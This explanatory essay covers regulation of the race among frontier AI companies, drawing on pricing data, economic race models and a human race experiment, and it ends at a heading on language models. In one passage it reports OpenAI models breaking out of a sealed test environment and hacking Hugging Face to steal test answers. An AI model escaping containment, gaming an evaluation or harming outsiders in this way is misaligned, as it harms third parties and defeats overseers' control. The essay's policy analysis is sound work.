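# Regulating the race to build more capable AI models

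## What does it mean for AI companies to race on capability instead of price?

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time. Few companies can build one, because training it takes data centres full of specialised chips. These companies compete on price, trying to win customers by charging less for AI of a given quality. They also compete in a capability race, in which each tries to develop or release a more capable model before its rivals do. Governments have dealt with price competition for more than a century, mostly through antitrust law, which targets monopolies and cartels, but they have much less experience with a race that the leading companies themselves publicly say is going too fast.

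### The companies and what they sell

Four American companies lead the race in December 2026. Anthropic makes the Claude models, OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it, and Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google's parent Alphabet, makes Gemini. The fourth is SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which owns the AI business formerly known as xAI. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) treats these as the four biggest laboratories. Meta also has a large research staff. Chinese developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes Chinese open-weight models as closing the gap.

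Most of these companies now answer to public shareholders. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it listed in June 2026, and Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI is the exception, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that it would not list in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

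Anthropic's business is typical enough to serve as an example. It sells subscriptions to individuals, at $20 a month for the basic plan and $100 to $200 for the larger one, according to *Meet the Father of Claude*, a profile by the investment firm InterCapital. Developers whose software sends text to the model pay by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word. Large organisations sign contracts that reserve capacity at a fixed rate. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* attributes more than half of revenue to enterprise customers together with Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports from the company's share prospectus that third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and that about 250 customers had each brought in more than $10 million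 over twelve months. A policy to protect buyers on price would therefore often protect large corporations.

### One launch in two competitions

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released the model Claude Fable 5.2. According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test, compared with 32.4% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, 42.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 41.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Gemini led by 53.9% to 51.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows. Customers, investors and rivals use tables of scores like these to judge who is ahead in the capability race.

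The same launch cut the price by 20%. Fable 5.1 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and Fable 5.2 costs $8 and $40. The price of a job with five million input tokens and one million output tokens therefore fell from $100 to $80. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reported the record scores and the price cut in a single headline.

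The two competitions are easy to confuse because a gain in capability is partly a price cut. A customer who was content with Fable 5.1 now gets something better for less, so the price of Fable 5.1's level of quality has probably dropped by more than a fifth (unless the new model uses more tokens on the same job). But a company can improve its models without cutting prices, or cut prices without improving its models, and only because of this can policy favor one over the other. Anthropic could have cut the price of Fable 5.1 and trained nothing new. It could also have launched a better model at the old price, which is close to what it did in September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 kept the base price of the June model, while the charge for reusing text the model had already processed fell by 75%. The June launch also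 combined a better model with a lower price. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* announced a price less than half that of the earlier Claude Mythos Preview.

### Three uses for the same chips

Compute is the computing capacity (chips, data centres and power) that a company uses to train and run its models. Companies use it to serve customers through inference, which means running a finished model. Capability researchers use it for training runs and the many smaller experiments that precede them. Safety researchers use it to test models for dangerous behaviour and to find ways of controlling them.

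Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment that shows how similar safety research and capability research are. The company gave a group of Claude agents an open safety problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and let them propose hypotheses, run tests and share results. The goal was to close the gap between how well the weak supervisor performed alone and how well the strong model performed when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in a week. The agents closed 97% of it over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute, although the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. Capability research follows the same cycle of proposing ideas, running tests and measuring results, and it uses the same machines.

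Those machines are scarce. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. According to the prospectus, as quoted by Rijo, the swing came mainly from $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice, which costs far more than compute under multi-year contracts, and $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations. A company paying that kind of premium has no idle chips, so any computing time it spends on safety experiments is time it can't use to serve customers or build the next model. Anthropic has also signed commitments of about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. About $121 billion of that goes to the cloud business of Google, which is also a rival.

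Because the pool of chips is shared, a policy aimed at one use also affects the others. Lower prices increase usage, which shifts chips from research to inference, but they may also bring in revenue that pays for more chips. Which effect is larger is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between companies. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that all the companies underinvest massively in safety, even from their own point of view, and that shifting resources there would be worth some lost speed.

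### Developing, using and releasing a model

A company first develops a model, then usually uses it internally, and only later, if at all, releases it to outsiders. A law can apply at any of these stages, and much of the argument about regulating the race depends on which stage a proposal covers.

The US government's improvised measures of summer 2026 applied to the release of models. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Anthropic suspended both models for several weeks. OpenAI then had to postpone the general launch of GPT-5.6 and offer it in tiers with limited access, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Companies can also release one model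 with different levels of access. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards against misuse and is open to everyone, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply for Mythos.

A rule on releasing models does not cover what happens before release. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol. The other was a more capable research prototype that OpenAI said "was never intended for public release", so no condition on release would have applied to it.

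Internal use is also the stage at which recursive self-improvement would occur, meaning AI systems doing much or all of the work of building their successors. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its own codebase. In a post that the programmer Simon Willison shared on 10 June (Willison 2026), the AI researcher Jeremy Howard sketched a rule for this stage alone, under which the company with the top model must not use it for frontier AI work and everyone else should have access to it. Howard does not want to slow recursive self-improvement, but he argued that a company which claims to want that should start with its own use. The rule is an instructive example of design because it restricts internal use and widens release at the same time.

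Rules on development come earliest. The best known is the compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. A company can also stop without a rule requiring it. Altman said the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause model training.

### Who bears the risk

Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test, yet its staff had to detect and contain the intrusion. Economists call this kind of cost an externality because it falls on someone outside the activity that produced it, as factory smoke falls on the neighbours. The hazard externality of the capability race is the part of the risk from one company's speed that falls on others, while that company keeps the revenue and the lead.

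Competition between AI companies may lead to a race to the bottom, in which each company trims its precautions because the others are trimming theirs. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI thinks this is the default, since competition rewards those willing to "move fastest and accept the most risk". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agrees that commercial incentives can push that way. But Anthropic began with the hope that it could build carefully, still succeed commercially, and so make safety one of the things on which AI companies compete. Amodei (2026) calls this a "race to the top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

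A race to the top works only if paying customers care about the safety being improved. A bank will pay extra for a model that does not leak its records or damage its files. It has little reason to pay extra for a model that is less likely to break into a stranger's servers during an internal test, and the stranger is not a customer. A race to the top can therefore plausibly improve the safety that buyers notice while leaving most of the hazard externality unchanged. Amodei has moved toward this view. By September he had concluded that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough and that capabilities had to improve more slowly.

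### How the question reached government

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published its essay on recursive self-improvement, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. They argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, and they expected Anthropic to use that option if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. They thought a pause by one laboratory would do little more than change who was in the lead. OpenAI had taken a different position a day earlier, saying that the pace of AI should not be left to any one company and that democratic governments must set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*. By 16 July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported, Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, were converging on the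 need for regulation. OpenAI disclosed the breach five days later.

On 28 July, 1,224 employees of frontier companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately slowing, but not stopping, capability development so that safety work can keep up. The signatories wrote that society may need "the option to buy time", and that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

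The statement's weight depends on who signed it. Mowshowitz reproduces a count of 546 signatories from Anthropic (9.8% of staff), 350 from OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 from Google (1.9%). The percentages are rough because the staff totals come from LinkedIn. Signatories were a small minority of staff, but they included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. By early August the total had reached 1,324, according to Willison (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, so the employees who signed were hardly defying management. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, thought the wording still understated the danger. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, disagreed for the opposite reason, arguing that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability,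 should not be "restricted to a few institutions", as Semafor's *OpenAI, Anthropic back calls for US to pace tech development* reported.

By September, politicians were also describing a race. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), a warning issued on 3 September by the sponsors of three state laws, begins "As the AI labs race". On 12 September Amodei published his essay, which called for outside evaluators inside every frontier company and then for coordinated limits, first among democracies and later worldwide. Musk wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour, and Altman and Hassabis agreed later that day. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said a refusal would reveal "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning regulation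 that comes to serve the companies it is meant to restrain.

Sacks has a point about Anthropic's conduct. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's October prospectus as a promise to accept the evaluators even if other companies don't, but to slow down only if the whole industry does. In the prospectus, Anthropic also warns investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in having AI build AI. Fable 5.2 came out eight weeks after the endorsements. Outsiders cannot tell from the launches whether a company sincerely thinks slowing down alone is useless or never meant to slow down, because it would behave the same way in either case. Meanwhile, a lawsuit alleges that the endorsements are an illegal agreement, and a White House accord provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed.

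### The possible answers

One answer is for government to restrain how fast companies develop or internally deploy more capable models, and leave prices to the market. Ideally it would do this through a common rule, which limits development speed for every frontier company at once. The case for this approach rests on the hazard externality. Customers can refuse a bad price, but a model's risks also fall on people who never bought it and have no way to opt out.

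Another option is to act on prices. Regulators would treat AI like any other market, where the familiar danger is that a few sellers stop competing, and would try to keep many rivals in the market and buyers free to switch. On this view, rapid progress is a benefit because each new model gives customers more for their money. People who doubt that the race makes AI less safe, or who distrust the companies now asking for limits, have reason to prefer this approach.

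The remaining option is to regulate both the race and prices with different tools, for instance safety duties on development and internal use alongside ordinary antitrust enforcement on what companies charge. This may be the right approach, but the tools can work against each other. Limiting the speed of development may protect the leading companies from competition and let them charge more. Antitrust enforcement that brings in more rivals may speed up the race. Antitrust authorities also have good reason to distrust agreements between competitors, including agreements on the pace of development.

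## Why would competing companies go faster than they would choose together?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with this exchange. If both men meant it, two of the leading companies are developing AI faster than they would choose to together.

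Economic theory offers two explanations, and they call for different policies. In the first, each company gains by speeding up even if its rivals hold back, so companies would break a promise to slow down and only an enforced limit would work. In the second, each company wants to slow down if its rivals do and to race if they race, so companies mainly need a way to see what the others are doing.

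### Cutting corners to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) first formalized the argument. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random from between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

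A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If two teams with e = 1 and μ = 1 both take complete precautions, and neither knows either team's capability, there is no disaster and each has an even chance of winning, so each has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team then lowers its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5%. One in ten of its wins now ends in disaster, but its expected payoff still rises to about 0.54, so both teams are tempted to cut safety.

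Teams stop cutting when a further cut would gain them nothing. With n teams, a small cut ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The same cut adds a risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when ε·se/μ = ε/n, which gives s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. For the two teams in the example, s = 0.5. Disaster strikes half the time, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25, half of what it would have been if neither had cut anything.

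In the formula, safety falls as enmity between teams rises or as more teams join the race. It rises with μ, because a team gains little from cutting corners when abilities vary widely.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information also increases the risk of disaster. If the two teams know each other's capabilities as well as their own, the probability of disaster rises from one half to two thirds, because a leader with a rival close behind drops its precautions to stay ahead. A later reply, *Information Hazards in AI Races*, qualifies this finding. Information can raise or lower the overall risk, because rivals compete less when they discover that they are far apart and more when they discover that they are close.

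In this model, all the teams choose once, at the same time, so no team can respond to what another does. The model also doesn't represent the passage of time, so it can't be used to measure how much faster a race goes. Later work has added responses and time, but in separate models.

### The price of one month's delay

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), by an economist at Texas A&M University, added timing to the analysis. It models several companies during a "takeoff period" that starts with a model that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company divides its compute between customers, capability research and safety research, and devoting a larger share to research ends the period sooner.

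Slowing down has a benefit and a cost even for safety. Safety researchers get longer to learn before each new level of capability arrives, but the world also spends longer with each dangerous model in use. In Gan's baseline the benefit is larger, so delay reduces risk. (If safety researchers learned nothing during the delay, neither the companies nor a common rule would have any reason to slow down.)

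A company that reaches the end without a catastrophe has its ordinary business, worth B, and some chance of a prize Π for commercial leadership. A catastrophe at any company destroys everyone's stake. The rest of the argument needs five symbols:

- N is the number of companies.
- r is the monthly discount rate, the proportion of its stake that a company loses by waiting one more month for it.
- π is the prize's share of the industry's total final value, Π/(Π + NB).
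- κ measures how much a head start helps. Each month of lead multiplies a company's odds against a rival by e^κ, where e is now the usual mathematical constant.
- V is the value of a month, meaning the hazard that the industry avoids if every company arrives a month later. Hazards add up over time, and a total of H corresponds to a catastrophe probability of 1 − e^(−H). For small numbers the hazard and the probability are nearly the same.

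Suppose the companies are level and one of them considers arriving a month later. It runs one of N frontier programmes, so its delay avoids only V/N of the hazard. Waiting costs it r. It also slips in the contest for the prize. Its chance of winning was 1/N, and a month's delay lowers that chance by κ × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N). Multiplying by the prize and dividing by the company's expected stake, Π/N + B, turns this into a proportional loss of κ(N−1)π/N. The company accepts the delay only if

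V/N ≥ r + κ(N−1)π/N, or, multiplying by N, V ≥ Nr + κ(N−1)π.

Under a common rule, every company arrives a month later. The industry avoids all of V, no company's odds of winning change, and the only downside is the wait. The companies would therefore jointly accept the delay if V ≥ r.

The baseline has N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. The threshold for a racing company to accept a delay is therefore 3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.75% + 7.5% = 8.25% a month, while the threshold under a common rule is 0.25%. If a month of delay would avoid between 0.25% and 8.25%, all three companies would accept it together, but each would refuse it alone.

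The same point can be shown in dollars. Let B be $100 billion and the prize $300 billion, which gives π = 0.5 and an expected stake of $200 billion for each company. Suppose a month's delay by all three companies would lower the hazard by 3 percentage points, and a delay by one company alone would lower it by 1. The company that delays alone gains about $2 billion from the lower hazard, but it loses about $0.5 billion from the wait and $5 billion from its worse odds of winning the prize, so it ends up about $3.5 billion worse off. If all three delay, each gains $6 billion from the lower hazard and loses about $0.5 billion from the wait, so each ends up about $5.5 billion better off.

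Two forces raise the racing figure above 0.25%. The hazard externality adds (N−1)r, or 0.5%, because each company counts only a third of the risk that its speed creates. The contest adds the other 7.5%. One of the companies wins the prize however fast they all go, so anything a company gains in the contest comes from its rivals.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Gan then worked out how fast the companies would go under different arrangements.

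| Arrangement | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| No contest for the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These numbers are scenario inputs and their consequences, not estimates. The 18 months, the 75% and the three companies are judgments from a worked example in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a proposal for domestic regulation. Gan assumed the size of the prize, then set κ, the strength of the contest, at the value that would make racing companies spend exactly 50% of their compute on research. The model therefore assumes that companies race rather than predicting it.

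The comparisons are still informative, particularly the row with a limit on delay. A research share of 0.06% is effectively a pause, and few governments would maintain one for more than four years. A one-year delay is easier to imagine, but in this scenario it removes less than half as much risk as the full rule.

The share of the race that each force explains depends on which one Gan removes first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each company first has to count all of the hazard it creates, the risk falls to 33%, and the contest accounts for only 39% of the gap. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65%. The order matters because the forces multiply each other. A company that ignores two thirds of the hazard in effect triples every gain from speed, including its gain from the prize.

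The split changes if AI is less dangerous than in the baseline. Gan also ran the model with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the figure that the forecasting group Samotsvety gave in 2022 for a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100. At racing speed, a month of delay is then worth 1.7% instead of 8.3%, and the common rule lowers the risk from 25% to 3.8%. The contest explains 69% of this smaller gap when Gan removes it first and 20% when he removes it second, for an average of 44%, so the hazard externality is now the larger force. Someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe at full speed is nearer 25% than 75% has more reason to make companies pay for the risk they create, and somewhat less reason to try to change the prize.

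Many AI researchers think the danger is lower still, with survey medians of 5 to 10%. If the danger is below about 12%, the baseline no longer works, because discounting and the hazard externality would push companies past the 50% research share even with no prize to win. At 5%, a month's delay at that share is worth 0.31%, barely more than the 0.25% that a common rule requires, so companies choosing together would slow down only a little.

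One company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three cuts its research to 0.06% in the 75% scenario, the other two slow only from 50% to 35%. They slow because, with one contender nearly out, each has close to an even chance of winning the prize and less to gain from another month's lead. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is about 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound everyone. Milder restraint by one company achieves 28% to 30% of what the same limit would achieve if it bound everyone. A voluntary pledge by all three would not last either, because each would gain by going faster than the agreed speed. Anthropic's stated position is that it will slow down only if the whole industry does. A self-interested company in this model would say the same, but so might a company sincerely worried about risk, because it could calculate how much less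 it would achieve by slowing down alone.

### When rivals can respond

In Gan's model, each company chooses a research share once and keeps it. If one breaks a pledge, the others can't respond by speeding up, so nothing deters companies from breaking pledges. Gan acknowledges that companies able to react might behave differently.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can react to each other. Each chooses its speed at every moment, from 0 to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, the level of capability that society can handle, rises at a steady fraction g of full speed. Both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, but only while the more capable one is above the threshold. A company's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's. Racing means going at full speed. For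 two equally capable companies, pacing means keeping their capability at the threshold.

The result depends on how dangerous racing is, which Fudenberg and Koh summarise as an effective hazard λ:

- If λ is below (1−g)(α−β), the companies race. Going at full speed adds 1−g to the pace of both, and the extra profit outweighs the danger to them.
- If λ is between (1−g)(α−β) and (1−g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria, meaning that neither company gains by departing from either one alone.
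- If λ is above (1−g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not. A company in the lead would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does.

When the danger is low, both companies prefer the race, so they go no faster than they would choose together. Helping them coordinate would not slow them down, and any argument for slowing them has to be based on the harm to everyone else.

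The middle case fits the exchange between Hassabis and Amodei best. Fudenberg and Koh work through an example with α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3. They set λ at 0.9, between the resulting boundaries of 0.5 and 1. By their formulas, two level companies would each earn 0.40 per unit of initial profit by pacing for ever and 0.345 by racing for ever. But a leader that paces until its rival catches up, while the rival keeps racing, earns only 0.340. The same two companies, facing the same danger, could therefore end up in either equilibrium, depending on what each expects the other to do. A game model from the research organisation RAND similarly suggests that incentives will favour acceleration until coordination is based on common knowledge of the risks.

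The threat of a permanent race can also sustain pacing. Both companies pace until either breaks away, and then both race for ever. This works whenever both prefer pacing to racing, provided the hazard is not so high that the threat stops being credible. Faster safety progress, greater danger and more patience all make pacing easier to sustain. Greater danger would also slow the race in Gan's model if the contest stayed equally strong, but the published comparison doesn't show this because Gan resets κ to produce the same racing speed at each level of risk.

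A threat works only if rivals notice the breach, but companies use their models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore assume that a new model earns nothing and stays hidden from the rival until a fixed time after it is developed. If this lag is six months and safety advances at half of full speed, a company that starts racing in secret will be three months of full-speed work ahead when its rival finds out. The rival can then race too, but it can't regain the lead. So when the danger is moderate, pacing holds only if the lag is shorter than some critical length, though racing remains an equilibrium at every lag.

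The research prototype involved in OpenAI's July breach was one of these hidden models, since OpenAI never meant to release it. To shorten the lag, Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators, outside assessors with lasting, employee-like access to a company. They have in mind organisations such as METR, which already assesses the risks of AI agents inside the leading companies.

Visibility helps in Fudenberg and Koh's model because companies learn whether a rival is keeping to the pace and can match what it does. Knowledge of rivals did harm in the 2013 model, where teams learned how close the race was and could respond only by cutting corners.

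Even so, detecting a rival's stop faster doesn't always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model companies that cannot restart once they stop, and each suspects that its rival may be a "crazy type" that never stops. In one case, each company would like to stop immediately if the other did. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the companies may either stop immediately or race to disaster. Faster detection can at first rule out stopping immediately, because a company that expects to hear quickly about its rival's stop would rather wait for the news than go first. Early stopping becomes possible again only when detection is faster still.

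### When companies wait too long

Competition can also delay the release of a model. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) looks at the release of finished models rather than their development. In the paper, two companies each have a model that may be unsafe, and each can release it now or spend a period testing it first. Testing catches an unsafe model only some of the time, while release reveals for certain whether the model is safe. A company that releases an unsafe model pays a liability and withdraws it. A company that releases a safe model first keeps more than half of the market after its rival enters.

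In this example, testing is perfect, and the liability for releasing an unsafe model equals the profit from one period of selling a safe one. If each model has a 52% chance of being unsafe, early release loses 0.04 times that profit on average (0.52 minus 0.48). Testing would reveal the same information without that loss, so two companies acting together would wait.

Companies that decide separately may release early anyway. A head start is valuable if both models turn out to be safe, which happens 35.5% of the time if their flaws are moderately correlated. If the first company keeps 70% of the market instead of half, its head start is worth 0.355 × 0.2, or about 0.07. That exceeds the loss, so both companies release early. If it keeps 60%, the head start is worth about 0.036. Each company then waits if it expects the other to wait, but if it expects the other to release, it releases too,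 partly because the two would share the early loss. Choi and colleagues call this a "FOMO-driven" race to the bottom, after the fear of missing out. If the first company keeps only 55%, both wait.

If the two models have identical flaws, one company's release shows whether the other's model is safe. Suppose testing catches three in four unsafe models, each model has a 60% chance of being unsafe, and the first company to release keeps 60% of the market. The formulas then give each company 0.10 if both release early and 0.07 if both wait. If only one waits, it gets 0.16 because it learns from its rival's release without risking the liability, while the rival gets 0.04. Each company does better by waiting whatever the other does, so both wait and get 0.07 instead of the 0.10 they would get by both releasing early.

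As the chance of an unsafe model rises, the typical distortion changes from releasing too early to releasing too late. When the chance is high enough, there is no distortion, because nobody would release early under any arrangement.

Here, "too late" means later than would maximize the companies' joint profits. Much of the harm from an unsafe model falls on other people, and if that harm is large, the public may be better off with the delay. Choi and colleagues also assume that a company can withdraw a bad model before it does further damage, and that its rival can then learn from the accident. This fits a model that leaks customers' records fairly well, but not the catastrophe in Gan's model, which leaves no rivals. Companies may therefore be too cautious about recoverable accidents and too reckless about irreversible ones.

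### How much depends on the assumptions

Companies can race even without a winner-take-all prize. With Gan's fitted κ, a company a full year ahead of two level rivals has only a 55% chance of winning, against 33% if all three are level. But the results are very sensitive to κ. Halving it cuts the research share from 50% to 8% and the risk from 75% to 49%, while doubling it raises the research share to its maximum of 95% and the risk to 81%. Using a different approach, *Information Hazards in AI Races* similarly finds that races in which a small lead brings a large advantage are at least as dangerous as other races under most of the conditions it considers, and often more dangerous.

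Nobody has measured κ for the real industry. In the November tests, Claude led in programming and Gemini in business workflows, which suggests that a lead today is partial and brief. But once AI can do machine-learning engineering, which is when Gan's takeoff period begins, a better internal model would help a company build the next one faster. Choi and colleagues list this among the sources of first-mover advantage, along with user data and switching costs. The relevant κ is the one for that future market, which is probably higher than today's.

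Gan's assumption that safety effort is fixed is harder to defend. He holds it at 5% of compute and lets only speed vary, whereas competitors in the 2013 model gave up safety. When he raises safety effort to 25% for every company, they race faster, increasing research from 50% to 75%. The risk still falls, but only to 54%, compared with 4% under a common rule with the same safety effort. Gan therefore expects safety audits alone to leave the incentive to race intact. A realistic model would let companies choose both speed and safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) comes closer, because its companies divide scarce resources between the two. In that model, splitting the industry among more companies shifts resources towards speed.

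Gan's payoffs don't include revenue from customers, though his racing companies devote 45% of their compute to serving them. Adding revenue could change the result in either direction. A company would lose less by slowing down if it could immediately earn money from the freed chips, and Anthropic, which is short of chips, surely could. But a company with a better model also wins customers sooner, which is another reason to hurry.

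The omission matters even more for Gan's common rule, which maximises the companies' joint value. It leaves out what customers lose by waiting years for better models and what the public loses in a catastrophe, so 69 months is not an estimate of the right speed for society. Choi and colleagues include consumers' benefits when they assess welfare, but their main model leaves out price competition. None of these models compares the gain from a slower race with the harm from higher prices.

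Gan assumes that a catastrophe ruins every company, as do Fudenberg and Koh, whereas in Choi and colleagues' model a company bears losses only from its own unsafe release. Theorists disagree about what follows from a shared loss. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the shared loss doesn't affect each competitor's choice between racing and holding back. Roughly, if a rival will build the dangerous system anyway, holding back doesn't save anyone, so both sides race for fear of coming second. Fudenberg and Koh find that a shared loss can support restraint, because a company's decision to slow down can change what its rival does. The disagreement is mainly about whether rivals respond to each other, and much less about how bad the catastrophe would be.

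Some disasters would not be shared this way. OpenAI's breach in July harmed Hugging Face but not OpenAI's American rivals. When a disaster mainly harms outsiders, a company has less to lose by going fast than Gan or Fudenberg and Koh assume. The companies could then all agree on a pace that suits them but is still too fast for everyone else.

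## What evidence is there that the race reduces safety?

The formal models assume that precautions slow a company down and that a close rival makes it less willing to wait. Some evidence supports this. Volunteers in a simulated race tend to cut corners when a rival does, experts on AI risk rank racing among the most serious dangers, and two leading companies have written safety policies that depend on what their rivals do. But nobody has measured how much more careful a frontier company would be without rivals, and companies have held models back to their own disadvantage.

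### A race for £2

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 paid participants through the website Prolific and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant represented a company in a technological race against one other participant.

In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately. Against a Safe rival, a player earned 2.4 points for Unsafe and 1 for Safe, and against an Unsafe rival, 2 for Unsafe and 0.6 for Safe. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round, which makes nine rounds on average. The player in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the points.

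A winner who had chosen Unsafe in any round could suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Losers faced no setback.

The table below shows the expected winnings, in points, for a nine-round race under these rules. The last column shows how often participants chose Unsafe after the first round.

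| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | One Unsafe turn, rival always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe choices observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 103 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 99 | 7 | 56% |

Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but participants did not. Their taste for risky gambles, measured in an earlier task, also didn't predict who would choose Unsafe. The payoffs may explain the first result. A single Unsafe turn against a Safe rival wins the whole prize instead of half, and it is worth nearly as much at a maximum risk of 90% as at 10%. But participants chose Unsafe far more than once, and in the 90% group, a winner who chose it at the average rate had about an even chance of losing everything.

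The study's other findings deserve less confidence because they come from analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han chose after seeing these results. The clearest is that players copied each other. By the main estimate, a player who would choose Unsafe half the time after their rival chose Safe would choose it about 65% of the time after their rival chose Unsafe. In the preregistered version of the regression, which gives each pair its own baseline, the 65% falls to 57%, and the effect just misses statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may appear because some pairs were more reckless than others.

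The finding in the title, that falling behind makes people less safe, has weaker support. It is statistically significant in only one of the four main regressions that include race position, and only barely. In that regression, after both players chose Safe, a player who would choose Unsafe 50% of the time when level would choose it about 57% of the time when one step behind. After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimates are reversed, with leaders slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

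Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how people would have played without one. The setback also hit only the person who had taken the risks, whereas the argument for regulating the race is based on harm to others. The experiment mainly supports the narrower claim that people hold back more readily when their rival does. This fits the scenario in Fudenberg and Koh's model where racing and pacing are both stable and visibility between companies matters most.

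### The same game with language models

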